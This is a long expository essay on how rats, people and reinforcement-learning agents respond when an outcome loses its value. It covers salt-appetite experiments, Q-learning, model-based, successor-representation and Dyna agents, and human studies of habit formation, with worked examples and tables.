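Five days later, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them less. Robinson and Berridge point out that the rats had not tasted the 9% solution since the test day. However, they had been free to drink a weaker salt solution, so they had some chance to learn that salt was becoming less pleasant. Their first approach to the lever on the test day is stronger evidence, because they had not yet had any opportunity to learn.

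Robinson and Berridge note one other limitation of the experiment. The rats had already learned to approach a lever for sucrose, which may have made it easier for a second lever to become attractive, but this can't explain why the third lever didn't.

### What a cue can do that an action cannot

Robinson and Berridge conclude that a rat can want something without remembering a positive value for it. The salt lever brought back a sensory memory, the taste of strong salt, and the brain evaluated that taste according to the rat's current state. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to Dalbir Bindra in the 1970s and Frederick Toates in the 1980s. Bindra proposed that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to motivate. Toates added that this power depends on the animal's current state, just as the pleasantness of food depends on hunger.

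Robinson and Berridge use a formula from the 2009 model. If we leave out a term for events further in the future, it is

wanting = r + log κ

where r is the value the rat has learned for the cue and κ stands for the present state of its reward system. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so wanting equals the learned value. If r is −1 and sodium deficiency raises κ to 20, wanting becomes about +2 (these numbers are also invented). The formula describes the reversal, but it leaves open how the brain chooses which cues to boost. A rise in κ that applied to every cue would have made the sucrose lever more attractive too. The boost must therefore be specific to salt, which means that the rat has to know which taste each lever predicts. Peter Dayan and Berridge later built a computational model around that requirement.

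Evidence from the brain fits the idea that cue and state act together. In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The salt lever combined with sodium deficiency raised Fos by about 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens shell. Sodium deficiency alone raised it less and in fewer regions. The groups were small. The increase was not statistically reliable in the orbital frontal cortex, where Baltz and colleagues had interfered with value updating in mice.

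The rats approached the salt lever as a cue, and pressing it never earned anything, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that rats need re-exposure to adjust an action they perform for its outcome. Salt experiments have caused confusion on this point because sodium-deprived rats do press a lever more in a place where they have received salt. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, for example, cites responding for salt as a case in which animals adjust to a state they have never experienced.

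An experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas in 1983 shows why extra pressing is not enough evidence that rats are pressing to get salt. Some rats earned salt solution by pressing a lever and got plain water free, while others earned the water and got the salt solution free. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium for the first time and gave them an extinction test. Sodium deficiency increased their pressing, and the increase was greater when they had received more salt in training. But it was just as large in the rats whose pressing had earned only water. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, the ones that had earned water should have pressed less.

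The salt seems to have made the chamber exciting, and the excited rats pressed the lever because it was the obvious thing to do there. This is Pavlovian control, similar to the boost that Balleine and colleagues propose for actions close to the food. Robinson and Berridge agree that rats whose choices depend on remembered outcomes must taste the salt in the new state before those choices change.

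However, responses to cues do not always change at once. Studies of rats that approach a lever signalling food have differed on whether illness reduces the approach, and the effect seems to depend partly on where the rats were when they ate the food and became ill. Calling a behaviour Pavlovian therefore does not fully explain why it can change without re-exposure.

### Two routes to a new value

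Steven Byrnes, who writes on the neuroscience of motivation, proposes that distance from the outcome matters more than the division between cues and actions. In his account, the brain makes two kinds of learned prediction. One is a general estimate of how good a thought or plan is, learned from past outcomes. The other consists of many narrow predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue or that the animal is about to gag. Both kinds go to largely innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that monitor the body's needs.

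A change in bodily state can alter behaviour in two ways. First, the general estimate can change because the animal has learned that this drink is good when it is thirsty. This requires experience, and it is how Byrnes explains incentive learning. Second, the innate circuits can respond differently to the same narrow prediction, which requires no experience of the new state. For example, a rat that expects salt gets a signal to stay away when it has enough sodium and to approach when it has too little.

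Byrnes suggests that narrow predictions fade quickly over time and intervening steps, while the general estimate extends much further. In the salt experiment, the liquid arrived as the lever withdrew, so the lever could trigger the narrow prediction. A rat that presses for sucrose still has to go to the magazine and open it, so the narrow prediction at the lever is too weak to affect behaviour.

Dickinson illustrates the difference with a story about himself. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon in the afternoon and later vomited after drinking too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty, and watermelon still appealed to him, so he set out to find some. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

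Byrnes's account explains the panel, the closing action and the salt lever with one principle, more directly than the division between Pavlovian and instrumental control does. It also explains how a rat can have all the information it needs and still fail to act on it. The innate circuits can value salt or sugar according to the body's needs, but they receive no strong prediction of either when the rat is at the lever. The account is looser than it seems, though, because a narrow prediction could fade at different rates for salt, nausea and thirst, and choosing the rate for each case could fit almost any result. Byrnes also acknowledges that the salt experiment and the lever-pressing experiments differ in outcome as well as timing.

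He also suggests that the salt-deprived rats may have been generalising from their earlier lives. Rats on a normal diet may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium while eating slightly salty food. They could then have learned that salt is good in that condition and generalised this to a much stronger solution. In the averaging formula, a few good experiences of salt would have to outweigh more than 50 disgusting ones, which is possible if bodily state counts for far more than taste. But the results of Dickinson and Nicholas count against this explanation. If rats already valued salt when short of sodium, those that had earned it by pressing should have pressed more than those that had earned water, and they did not.

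### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The existing experiments do not separate these explanations well because they change several things at once. An experiment could hold the cues constant by giving rats a single rod that they push left for salt solution or right for water. The rod looks the same and is in the same place for both actions, so it cannot be a cue for one drink more than the other. Thirsty rats with plenty of sodium would learn both actions, then take an extinction test when short of sodium for the first time. In one version the liquid would go straight into the mouth after each push, and in another it would arrive after some seconds or a further action.

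| Explanation | Liquid arrives at once | Liquid arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| Only cues change value without tasting | Both pushes increase equally | Both pushes increase equally |
| The outcome has to be near | Pushes for salt increase more | Both pushes increase equally |
| Rats generalise from earlier life | Pushes for salt increase more | Pushes for salt increase more |

Dickinson and Nicholas's result belongs in the right-hand column because their rats had to go to the place where the drinks arrived. The result favours the first two explanations. The experiment with immediate delivery would be new.

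An experimenter could test whether earlier experience matters by controlling what rats drink from weaning. If dilute sucrose needs no re-exposure because it tastes like water, rats that have only ever drunk a strongly flavoured fluid should need re-exposure to the sucrose. A similar test for salt could give some young rats mildly salty food during brief periods of sodium deficiency and keep others constantly well supplied with sodium. If generalisation explains why the salt lever is attractive, the attraction should be much weaker in the second group.

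A last experiment would test whether salt is special. Sodium deficiency can kill, and evolution may have given rats a ready-made response to it that they lack for other needs. The experimenters would keep the levers and mouth tubes of the Dead Sea study but train hungry rats to expect a squirt of an unfamiliar food solution, then test them while they are full for the first time. If the rats immediately stopped approaching the food lever, without having tasted the solution while full, that would be evidence against a mechanism specific to salt.

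## What do model-free and model-based agents do when an outcome loses its value?

A small problem shows how four common kinds of reinforcement-learning agent respond when an outcome loses its value. An agent starts at a junction. Going left leads to a food pellet and a reward of 10, and going right leads to a dish of sucrose and a reward of 6. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. With enough training, all four agents learn these values and go left.

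The experimenter then puts the agent next to the pellet, without letting it pass through the junction. Eating the pellet now brings a reward of −5, and the agent eats it often enough to learn this. The agent therefore gets the experience with the devalued outcome that some of Balleine and Dickinson's rats lacked. Finally, the experimenter returns the agent to the junction and records its first choice, before any food can arrive. Going left is now worth 0.9 × −5 = −4.5, so the agent should go right.

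### Four ways of learning the same values

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is the standard model-free method. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and after every step it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the state the agent has reached. The term in square brackets is the reward prediction error, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of this error the agent corrects in each update. Going left brings no reward itself, so its value comes entirely from the state it leads to, where the pellet is. Once eating the pellet has a value of 10, the value of going left settles at 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

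In the devaluation phase, the agent lowers the value of eating the pellet to −5 but doesn't change the value of going left. At the junction, going left still has a value of 9 and going right has a value of 5.4, so the agent goes left, towards a pellet it has already learned is bad. If the pellet is there when it arrives, the prediction error is 0.9 × −5 − 9 = −13.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of going left drops to 7.65, then 6.44, then 5.34, so the agent makes three trips to the left before it starts going right.

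A model-based agent computes the value of an action from the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the action leads to each state and the reward R(s) in each state:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and at states where a run ends, such as the food, the value is R(s). Eating the bad pellet changes R for the pellet from 10 to −5 and leaves T unchanged. At the junction the agent then computes 0.9 × −5 = −4.5 for left and 5.4 for right, so it goes right. If it instead learned rewards at a rate of 0.1, it would need three bad pellets to switch. The Q-learning agent also needs three, but it has to reach each one by going left from the junction.

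The model-based agent stops going left only if its reward estimate keeps up with the change. If it takes a plain average of past rewards, it has the same problem as a rat that has eaten many pellets while hungry. After 100 pellets worth 10 each and 30 worth −5 each, the average is 6.5, so the agent estimates that going left is worth 5.9 and still goes left.

The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies between the two. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state from there, with later visits discounted. *Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. If V lists the values of all the states, r their rewards, and T the probabilities of moving between them under the agent's current behaviour, then

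V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

where I is the identity matrix. *Reward Bases* calls M the successor matrix. Because M and r are separate, an agent that has stored M can find the new values at once when r changes. In the example, going left leads to the pellet one step later, so its stored occupancy for the pellet is 0.9, and for the sucrose it is 0. Before devaluation the agent computes 0.9 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 9, and afterwards 0.9 × −5 + 0 × 6 = −4.5. It goes right.

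The agent can learn M without a model of individual steps. It uses a rule very like that of Q-learning, with visits in place of rewards:

M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α [1(s = x) + γ M(s′, x) − M(s, x)]

The term 1(s = x) is 1 when the agent is in state x and 0 otherwise. This version counts visits from the current state onwards, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* does. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) instead counts from the next state, so the occupancy one step ahead is 1 and the two actions are worth 10 and 6. The agent makes the same choices under both versions.

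The main advantage of storing M is speed. Carvalho and colleagues explain that each pass of value iteration, a standard planning method, takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is about 4 million steps per pass, and value iteration usually needs several passes. An agent with a stored M does 1,000 multiplications for each action it considers.

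The last agent uses Dyna, a design that Richard Sutton published in 1990. Like a Q-learning agent, it chooses actions by looking up their stored values, but it also learns a model of the environment and practises with it between real steps. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) describes the cycle. The agent picks a state and action from its past at random, draws the next state and the reward from its model, and applies the Q-learning rule as if the step had just happened.

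Immediately after the devaluation phase, before it has replayed any experience, a Dyna agent still has a stored value of 9 for going left, and it goes left. Each replay of "junction, left" produces the same prediction error as a real trip does for the Q-learning agent, so three replays lower the value to 5.34. The agent picks each replay at random, with equal probability, from the example's four state-action pairs (going left, going right, eating the pellet, drinking the sucrose). On average, it needs about 12 replays to pick "junction, left" three times. An experimenter who gives the agent enough time to replay before the test will see it go right.

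| Agent | What it stores | Value of left at the test | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Action values | 9 | Left |
| Model-based | Transitions and rewards | −4.5 | Right |
| Successor representation | Expected visits and rewards | −4.5 | Right |
| Dyna, no replay yet | Action values and a model | 9 | Left |
| Dyna, after much replay | Action values and a model | Close to −4.5 | Right |

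### Two controllers in one agent

None of these agents alone explains the overtraining effect in rats. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) reproduced it by giving one simulated animal both a model-based and a Q-learning controller and having the less uncertain one select each action.

Each controller keeps a probability distribution over the value of an action instead of a single number, and the variance of that distribution is the controller's uncertainty about the action's average reward. A lever that delivers a reward at random half the time leaves no uncertainty in this sense if the controller has learned that the probability is exactly one half.

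The two controllers start with equally little knowledge, but the model-based one improves faster because it applies each experience to all its values at once, whereas Q-learning passes value back one step at a time. With a learning rate of 0.5, a Q-learning agent that finds the pellet for the first time raises the value of eating it from 0 to 5, but its value for going left at the junction stays at 0 until the next trip, when it rises to 2.25. A model-based agent would learn in a single trip that left leads to food.

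Long practice removes much of this disadvantage, but planning still accumulates errors with each step. Daw and colleagues represent these errors as noise, which arises because a planner has to take shortcuts through a large tree of possible futures. Q-learning looks up stored values, so it adds no such noise. Both controllers also assume that the task may change without warning, so they gradually give old experience less weight and never become completely certain.

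Some invented numbers show how control can pass from the model-based controller to the Q-learning controller. Suppose that after brief training and devaluation, the model-based controller values going left at −4.5 with a variance of 2, and the Q-learning controller values it at 9 with a variance of 3. The agent uses the more certain estimate, −4.5, and goes right. After long training, the Q-learning variance might fall to 1, while search noise keeps the model-based variance at 2. The agent then uses 9 and goes left, although it knows as much about the pellet as before. Daw and colleagues mention that the brain might instead average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more certain one. If each weight is 1 divided by the variance, the average in the second case is (9 × 1 − 4.5 × 0.5) ÷ 1.5 = 4.5. This is less than the 5.4 for going right, so the agent goes right. Whether overtraining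 produces a habit can therefore depend on how the agent combines the two estimates.

A simulated animal pressed a lever and then entered the food magazine. Early in training, the model-based system controlled lever pressing, and devaluation reduced pressing. After many rewarded trials, the Q-learning system took over pressing, and devaluation no longer affected it. The model-based system still controlled magazine entry, which is one step nearer to the food and needs less search.

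Daw and colleagues then gave the simulated animal a lever and a chain that earned different foods. This spread its experience over more states and actions, which hurt Q-learning more than the model-based controller. The model-based controller continued to control both actions however long the training lasted. Rats with two actions and two outcomes also tend to remain sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, which may explain some of the failures to find an overtraining effect. The agent at the junction also has two actions and two outcomes, so a mixed agent of this kind might go right no matter how often it had practised.

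The theory's overtraining effect depends on the search noise. Without it, the model-based controller would probably keep its advantage at every stage, because it uses the same data more efficiently. Daw and colleagues assumed the noise rather than measuring it, and they compared their simulations with the general pattern of the experimental results, not with exact rates of pressing. They also call the evidence about nearby actions less persuasive. In the rat study they reproduce, the drop in magazine entries after extensive training was reliable only in an analysis that combined the control rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

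They also propose that, in incentive learning, tasting the food makes the model-based controller more certain of a value it already has, which lets it take control from the habit system. Dickinson and Balleine instead hold that tasting supplies a new value. Rats with a disabled habit system should need to taste the food again only on Dickinson and Balleine's account.

Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2018), propose that the brain weighs the extra reward from planning against the time and mental effort it takes. While the rewards stay the same, planning adds nothing at the junction, because Q-learning also makes the agent go left. Once the pellet is bad, planning adds 9.9 to the value of the next choice, the difference between 5.4 and −4.5. But the agent has no reason to plan until it suspects a change. Kool and colleagues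 cite evidence that planning draws on limited mental resources. In a game in which people chose twice in a row for a chance of a reward, those who had to hold numbers in mind at the same time showed almost no sign of planning.

### Changing the route instead of the food

In the devaluation test, a successor-representation agent and a model-based agent behave alike. To tell them apart, an experimenter can keep the foods' values the same and change which food a place leads to. The agent has to learn about this change without going back to the junction, so the example needs an extra step. Suppose left leads to a room with a door to the pellet, and right leads to another room with a door to the sucrose. Both foods are now two steps away, so left is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and right is worth 4.86.

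The experimenter swaps the two foods, puts the agent in each room in turn, and lets it go through the door. The pellet is still worth 10 and the sucrose 6, but the pellet is now on the right, so the agent should go right. A model-based agent updates its record of where each door leads, computes 4.86 for left and 8.1 for right, and goes right. The successor-representation agent also learns where each room now leads, but its stored occupancies for the junction are from before the swap and still give the pellet 0.81 for going left. It multiplies this by 10, gets 8.1, and goes left.

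| Agent | Pellet falls to −5 | Foods change places |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Right | Left (wrong) |
| Model-based | Right | Right |
| Dyna, no replay yet | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Dyna, after much replay | Right | Right |

Carvalho and colleagues describe the successor representation as a compilation of the transitions that discards the individual steps. The agent stores a total for how often it will see the pellet after going left, but not which door that total depends on. A Q-learning agent similarly loses the individual rewards because it stores only their sum.

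M also depends on the agent's past behavior, so a successor-representation agent also fails to adapt to some changes in reward. Suppose the room on the right has a second door that leads to honey worth 2, and the agent never opens it. The agent's stored occupancy for honey is then 0. If the honey becomes worth 20, a model-based agent calculates that going right and opening the second door is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, and goes right. The successor-representation agent multiplies 20 by 0 and still goes left for the pellet. Researchers call this kind of change policy revaluation, because the agent would have to alter its later choices to benefit.

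Experimenters have compared the two kinds of change to find out what people store. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a common form of the task. People first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see the sequences again, starting from the second image. In one condition the two rewards have been swapped, and in the other the third images have been swapped while each keeps its reward. Finally, they choose between the two opening images, which they have not seen since the change. Researchers had traditionally taken success in either condition as a sign of model-based learning.

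In two behavioural studies reported in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted their choices more readily when the rewards had changed than when the sequence of states had. A pure planner should adjust equally well to both changes, and a pure Q-learning agent should adjust to neither. A pure successor-representation agent should fail completely when the sequence changes, but people did not. The researchers therefore favour a mixture, in which people supplement stored predictions with some planning or replay.

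A planner could produce the same result if it learned about rewards faster than about transitions. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* includes simulations of one, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions. With these rates in the two-room task, one bad pellet lowers the pellet's estimated reward from 10 to −3.5, and the agent goes right. But after a swap and one visit to each room, the agent still gives the old arrangement a probability of 0.7. It values left at 0.81 × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6) = 7.1 and right at 5.8, so it goes left. After a second visit to each room, the two values are almost equal, with right slightly higher. To rule out this planner, an experimenter would have to give people enough practice for even a slow learner to know the new sequence, then check whether the gap remained.

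It is also unclear how people would acquire such stored predictions. Researchers have often assumed that people learn them step by step, with an update like the one for M above, but according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, nobody has established this.

### Evidence that people replay experience

Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which Q-learning and correct planning both predict that people will not change their choices, while Dyna predicts that they will. Students chose between two images on a black screen. Image A paid 2 cents and led to a green screen, and image B paid 1 cent and led to a blue screen. Each colored screen offered two more images. The better one paid 2 cents on the green screen and 25 cents on the blue screen.

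The students never went through a whole rewarded run. They first made 20 unpaid choices on the black screen to learn where each image led. They made 20 more that paid only the 1 or 2 cents, and nearly all came to prefer A. Then they made 30 choices on the green and blue screens alone. Last, they made 10 choices on the black screen and saw the payments only after the phase ended.

Only the 1 or 2 cents counted in the last phase, so a planner who understood the task would still choose A. A Q-learning agent would too, because it had never chosen B and then collected the 25 cents. A Dyna agent would replay the step from B to the blue screen during the third phase and add the 25 cents, discounted or not, to its stored value for B. It could not then separate that amount from the rest of the value, so it would begin to choose B.

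In some conditions the students had to count high-pitched tones while they chose. Gershman and colleagues expected this to reduce replay. The table shows how often the students chose B before and after the phase on the coloured screens.

| Experiment | Condition | Chose B before | Chose B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1 | Counting in the third phase | 11% | 41% |
| 2 | No counting, 30 trials in the third phase | 12% | 53% |
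| 2 | Counting, 30 trials | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | No counting, 50 trials | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | Counting, 50 trials | 10% | 54% |
| 3 | Counting, then straight to the last phase | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Counting, then a three-minute rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4A | No counting | 17% | 55% |
| 4A | Counting in the last phase | 12% | 46% |

Every group shifted towards B. Counting reduced the shift after 30 trials but not after 50, as expected if replay needs time and counting only slowed it down. The students who counted had also learned the rewards on the coloured screens less well, which could explain the result of experiment 1 without any replay. But this can't explain the 50-trial result, because the students who counted still knew the rewards less well there, yet shifted to B as much as the others.

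The students who rested listened to a piano piece by Prokofiev and learned nothing new, yet they chose B more often than those who continued without a rest. This is the most specific evidence for replay, because a successor-representation agent would choose B even without a rest. Its stored occupancies already include the blue screen. The effect was modest (t = 2.13), and Gershman and colleagues report degrees of freedom that fit 119 participants, although they describe 106.

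The students might also have planned two steps ahead by mistake, since the opening instructions told them to take the later rewards into account. In experiment 4B, the instructions for the last phase therefore stated that the payments did not depend on the later screens, but nearly half of the choices were still for B. Counting during the last phase ought to interfere with planning, but it made no detectable difference in 4A or 4B. Bayes factors of 4.1 and 5.1 gave moderate evidence that it had no effect. Counting in that phase would not affect a successor-representation agent either, because it does its slow learning earlier. These two experiments are therefore stronger evidence against planning at the moment of choice than for replay.

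Gershman and colleagues showed in simulations that Dyna can reproduce the pattern, with one replay after each trial to represent counting and two to represent no counting. They did not fit the model to the data, and they accept that some versions of competition between controllers might also explain the results.

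## Does the test reliably show which kind of control an agent uses?

In the junction problem, we know the algorithm and work out what the agent will choose. An experimenter testing a rat, a person or an unfamiliar program has to infer the mechanism from the choice, and several mechanisms can lead to the same choice. An agent may keep working for a worthless outcome because it stores action values, because it has barely learned the task, or because it is planning with the wrong information. An agent can also stop working at once without planning.

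### Five attempts to create habits in people

If long practice turns actions into habits, people who have practised for longer should respond less to devaluation. Until 2018 only one experiment had shown this. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks and then let them eat one snack until they had had enough. People who had trained for three days adjusted their pressing less than people who had trained for one.

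*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce the same effect. The last column of the table gives a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models predict the data. A value above 1 favours the model in which practice does not change the effect of devaluation, and a value below 1 favours the model in which it does.

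| Experiment | People | Action | How the outcome lost its worth | Practice compared | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | Disconnecting the shock to one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| 1B | 72 | Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | Removing one earphone | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| 2 | 43 | Pressing a key for pictures of coins | Announcing that some coins now cost points | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
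| 3A | 64 | Pressing a key for sweets or corn chips | Eating one snack until full of it | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
| 3B | 51 | Pressing a key for sweets or popcorn | Eating one snack until full of it | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

In every experiment, people responded less for the devalued outcome. In Experiment 1A, pedal presses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. Extra practice did not reliably weaken this reduction in any experiment. Experiment 1B came closest to showing that it did (p = 0.062), but the people with the most practice were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least, as they would have been if a habit were growing. There is moderate evidence against an effect of practice in the last three experiments and almost none in the first two.

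Experiments 3A and 3B closely copied Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, but without the brain scanner used in the original. The rest periods also differed in length, and 3B used different snacks and a different way of having people eat their fill of one. Tricomi and colleagues told participants only on the first day that they need not keep pressing for food they no longer wanted, so the one-day group took the test soon after hearing this and the three-day group took it two days later. De Wit and colleagues repeated the instruction every day. They suspect that the difference is minor, but it means that fading memory of the instruction could explain the original result as well as practice can.

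Perhaps nobody in these experiments practised long enough to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one, with a range of 18 to 254. Alternatively, people may have formed habits and overridden them. In that case the test mainly measures how well goal-directed control is working, and a person who fails it may have weak goal-directed control and ordinary habits. Some evidence from people with obsessive-compulsive disorder fits this second explanation. On the coin task, their failures to adjust were associated with poor knowledge of which key earned which coin, but not with how well they knew which key to press for each cue.

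Contingency degradation, the other standard test for habit, has not done better. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes three preregistered experiments in which pressing a key first raised the chance of a reward and later lowered it. People who had trained for three days reduced their key pressing as much as people who had trained less.

### Rats that had barely learned

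Rats can also fail to respond to devaluation at the start of training, when a habit has had little time to form. Iguchi, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained 32 rats on an interval schedule that made a pellet available about once a minute. Different groups had 2, 8 or 16 daily sessions, and the 16-session group later continued to 31. Before one test each rat ate pellets for an hour, and before another it ate ordinary feed.

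Eating pellets clearly reduced pressing after 16 sessions but had no reliable effect after 2, 8 or 31. An experimenter who used only the devaluation test would therefore have classed the rats as habitual, then goal-directed, then habitual again. Iguchi and colleagues distinguished the two stages that were insensitive to devaluation by offering the rats the lever they had trained on together with one that had never earned anything. After 2 sessions, the rats pressed both levers without a reliable preference, but after 31 they pressed the trained lever almost exclusively.

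The result needs some caution. Each group had only 10 or 11 rats, and the rats with 2 or 8 sessions pressed less to begin with, which left less room for a drop. The rats that reached 31 sessions had already been through one round of tests without pellets. Other laboratories have found that rats respond to devaluation after very little training. Iguchi and colleagues suggest that their albino strain learns slowly, or that devaluing food by satiety gives different results from devaluing it by illness. In either case, the second lever makes it easy to check whether an animal has learned enough for the devaluation test to be informative.

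### A planner that files the illness elsewhere

Nathaniel Daw helped to propose in 2005 that habits come from model-free learning, but he has since shown that an agent that only plans can also produce habit-like behaviour. Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, simulated an agent that stores no action values and computes every choice from its model of the task. In some conditions, the agent kept pressing for a devalued pellet.

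The agent allows for an action to have different consequences on different occasions. It sorts its experiences into contexts based on the surroundings, whether a lever is present, when a trial starts, and the events that follow. For each context, it keeps a separate record of what follows each action. It is biased toward having few contexts, but it adds a new one when events fit the existing ones badly. To choose an action, it estimates which context it is in and plans with that context's record.

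Eating a pellet brings a reward of 1 during training, but during devaluation it brings illness, with a reward of −3. If the agent attributes the illness to a new context, it keeps two records, one in which pellets are good and one in which they are bad. When the lever comes back, the situation looks like training. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is 90% sure it is back in the training context. It expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × −3 = 0.6 from pressing for a pellet and eating it, so it presses. With these rewards, it would go on pressing as long as it was more than 75% sure.

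Garrett and colleagues ran 20 simulations of each condition. When the illness occurred in the training surroundings, the agents pressed less than control agents that had received pellets and illness separately. When it occurred in different surroundings, they pressed as much as the controls. Bouton and colleagues had already found this pattern in rats. The simulations also reproduced the overtraining effect without any change of surroundings. Agents with 30 training trials responded to devaluation, while agents with 60 did not reliably respond (p = 0.16). After more good pellets, a bad one is more surprising, so the agent is more likely to treat it as belonging to a different situation.

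The agents passed the consumption test in every condition, refusing the pellets even when they were still pressing the lever for them. The consumption test has no lever and starts with a pellet in front of the agent, so it resembles the illness sessions more than the training sessions. The usual check that a food has become unpleasant therefore doesn't establish that the agent will apply this knowledge at the lever.

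Re-exposure might not help either. The agent would probably assign a pellet eaten away from the lever to the illness context too, leaving the training record unchanged. This counts against the account as an explanation of Balleine and Dickinson's rats, which did press less after tasting sucrose again with no lever present. But it also means that an agent could keep pressing after re-exposure without acting from habit.

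Garrett and colleagues accept that their model has trouble with two other findings. First, an animal that has eaten until full is still full when it reaches the lever, so its state should remind it of the devaluation. Second, if pressing stops producing food, the agent would not expect food from pressing in a new context, so it should press less, whereas habitual animals keep pressing. The simulations show that a planner could look habitual after illness, but not how often rats do so for this reason.

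### Habits that store no value

Planning and stored action values both depend on reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, model a habit that does not. It grows whenever the agent takes an action in a given situation, whatever happens next. A simple rule of this kind is

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [c − H(s, a)]

where H is the strength of the habit, α is a learning rate, and c is 1 if the agent takes action a in state s and 0 if it takes a different action there. Unlike the Q-learning rule, this one has no term for reward. With α = 0.1, ten presses in a row raise H from 0 to 0.65 whether or not any pellets arrive.

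The agent also has a goal-directed controller, which learns which actions are rewarded, and it chooses by a weighted combination of the two. Each action strengthens the habit of repeating it, even if the goal-directed controller selected that action. A rat that presses a lever a thousand times because it wants pellets therefore acquires a strong tendency to press that does not depend on the pellets. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* (Miller, Ludvig and colleagues) simulates an agent for which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon favours B, but the habit favours A until the agent has chosen B consistently for a long time.

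This model can explain the effect of overtraining and the difference between ratio and interval schedules without any model-free learning. Miller and colleagues go further and class model-free learning as goal-directed, since it also chooses by value. They cite brain studies in which model-free and model-based signals mostly overlap, in regions that animals need for goal-directed behaviour, although a few studies have found the signals in separate regions.

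An extinction test cannot distinguish a stored action value from a value-free habit, because devaluing the outcome changes neither. A rewarded test might distinguish them. The Q-learning agent at the junction stopped taking the left-hand path after three trips to a bad pellet. A value-free habit of going left would get stronger with each of those trips, and would weaken only once something else in the agent made it go right.

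### Actions that run off as a unit

*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) keeps the planner but proposes that practice joins separate actions into a sequence, which the planner then chooses as a whole according to what the sequence has earned. This saves a great deal of computation, but the planner no longer evaluates the outcomes that occur partway through, so it doesn't respond when one of them is devalued. A planner that uses sequences should therefore be insensitive to devaluation only when the devalued outcome falls inside a sequence, whereas a model-free agent should be insensitive wherever it falls.

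Dezfouli and colleagues tested people on a version of the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. A person chooses between two options, say left and right. Left usually leads to one slot machine and right to another, but on about 30% of trials the choice leads to the other option's usual machine. The person then picks one of the machine's two arms and may win money. The chance of winning on each arm changes during the session, so people have to keep learning.

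The informative trials are those on which an unusual transition leads to a win. Suppose a planner values machine 1 at 0.5 and machine 2 at 0.4. Left is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 and right is worth 0.43, so it goes left. It ends up at machine 2, wins, and raises its estimate of that machine to 0.6. Left is now worth 0.53 and right is worth 0.57, so it goes right on the next trial. A model-free agent would have gone left again, since it had just won after going left. Experimenters therefore test whether how often people repeat their first choice depends on the win alone or on the win together with the kind of transition.

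The 15 participants each completed 270 trials, and their first choices depended on the combination, as a planner's would. But when they won and then repeated their first choice, they also tended to pull the same arm as before, even at the other machine, where that arm was not necessarily any good. They did not do this when they changed their first choice, so they had not simply come to prefer one arm. Dezfouli and colleagues conclude that people sometimes chose both actions together. Someone who repeats a winning pair of actions repeats the first one whichever machine it led to, which looks like model-free learning in the standard analysis.

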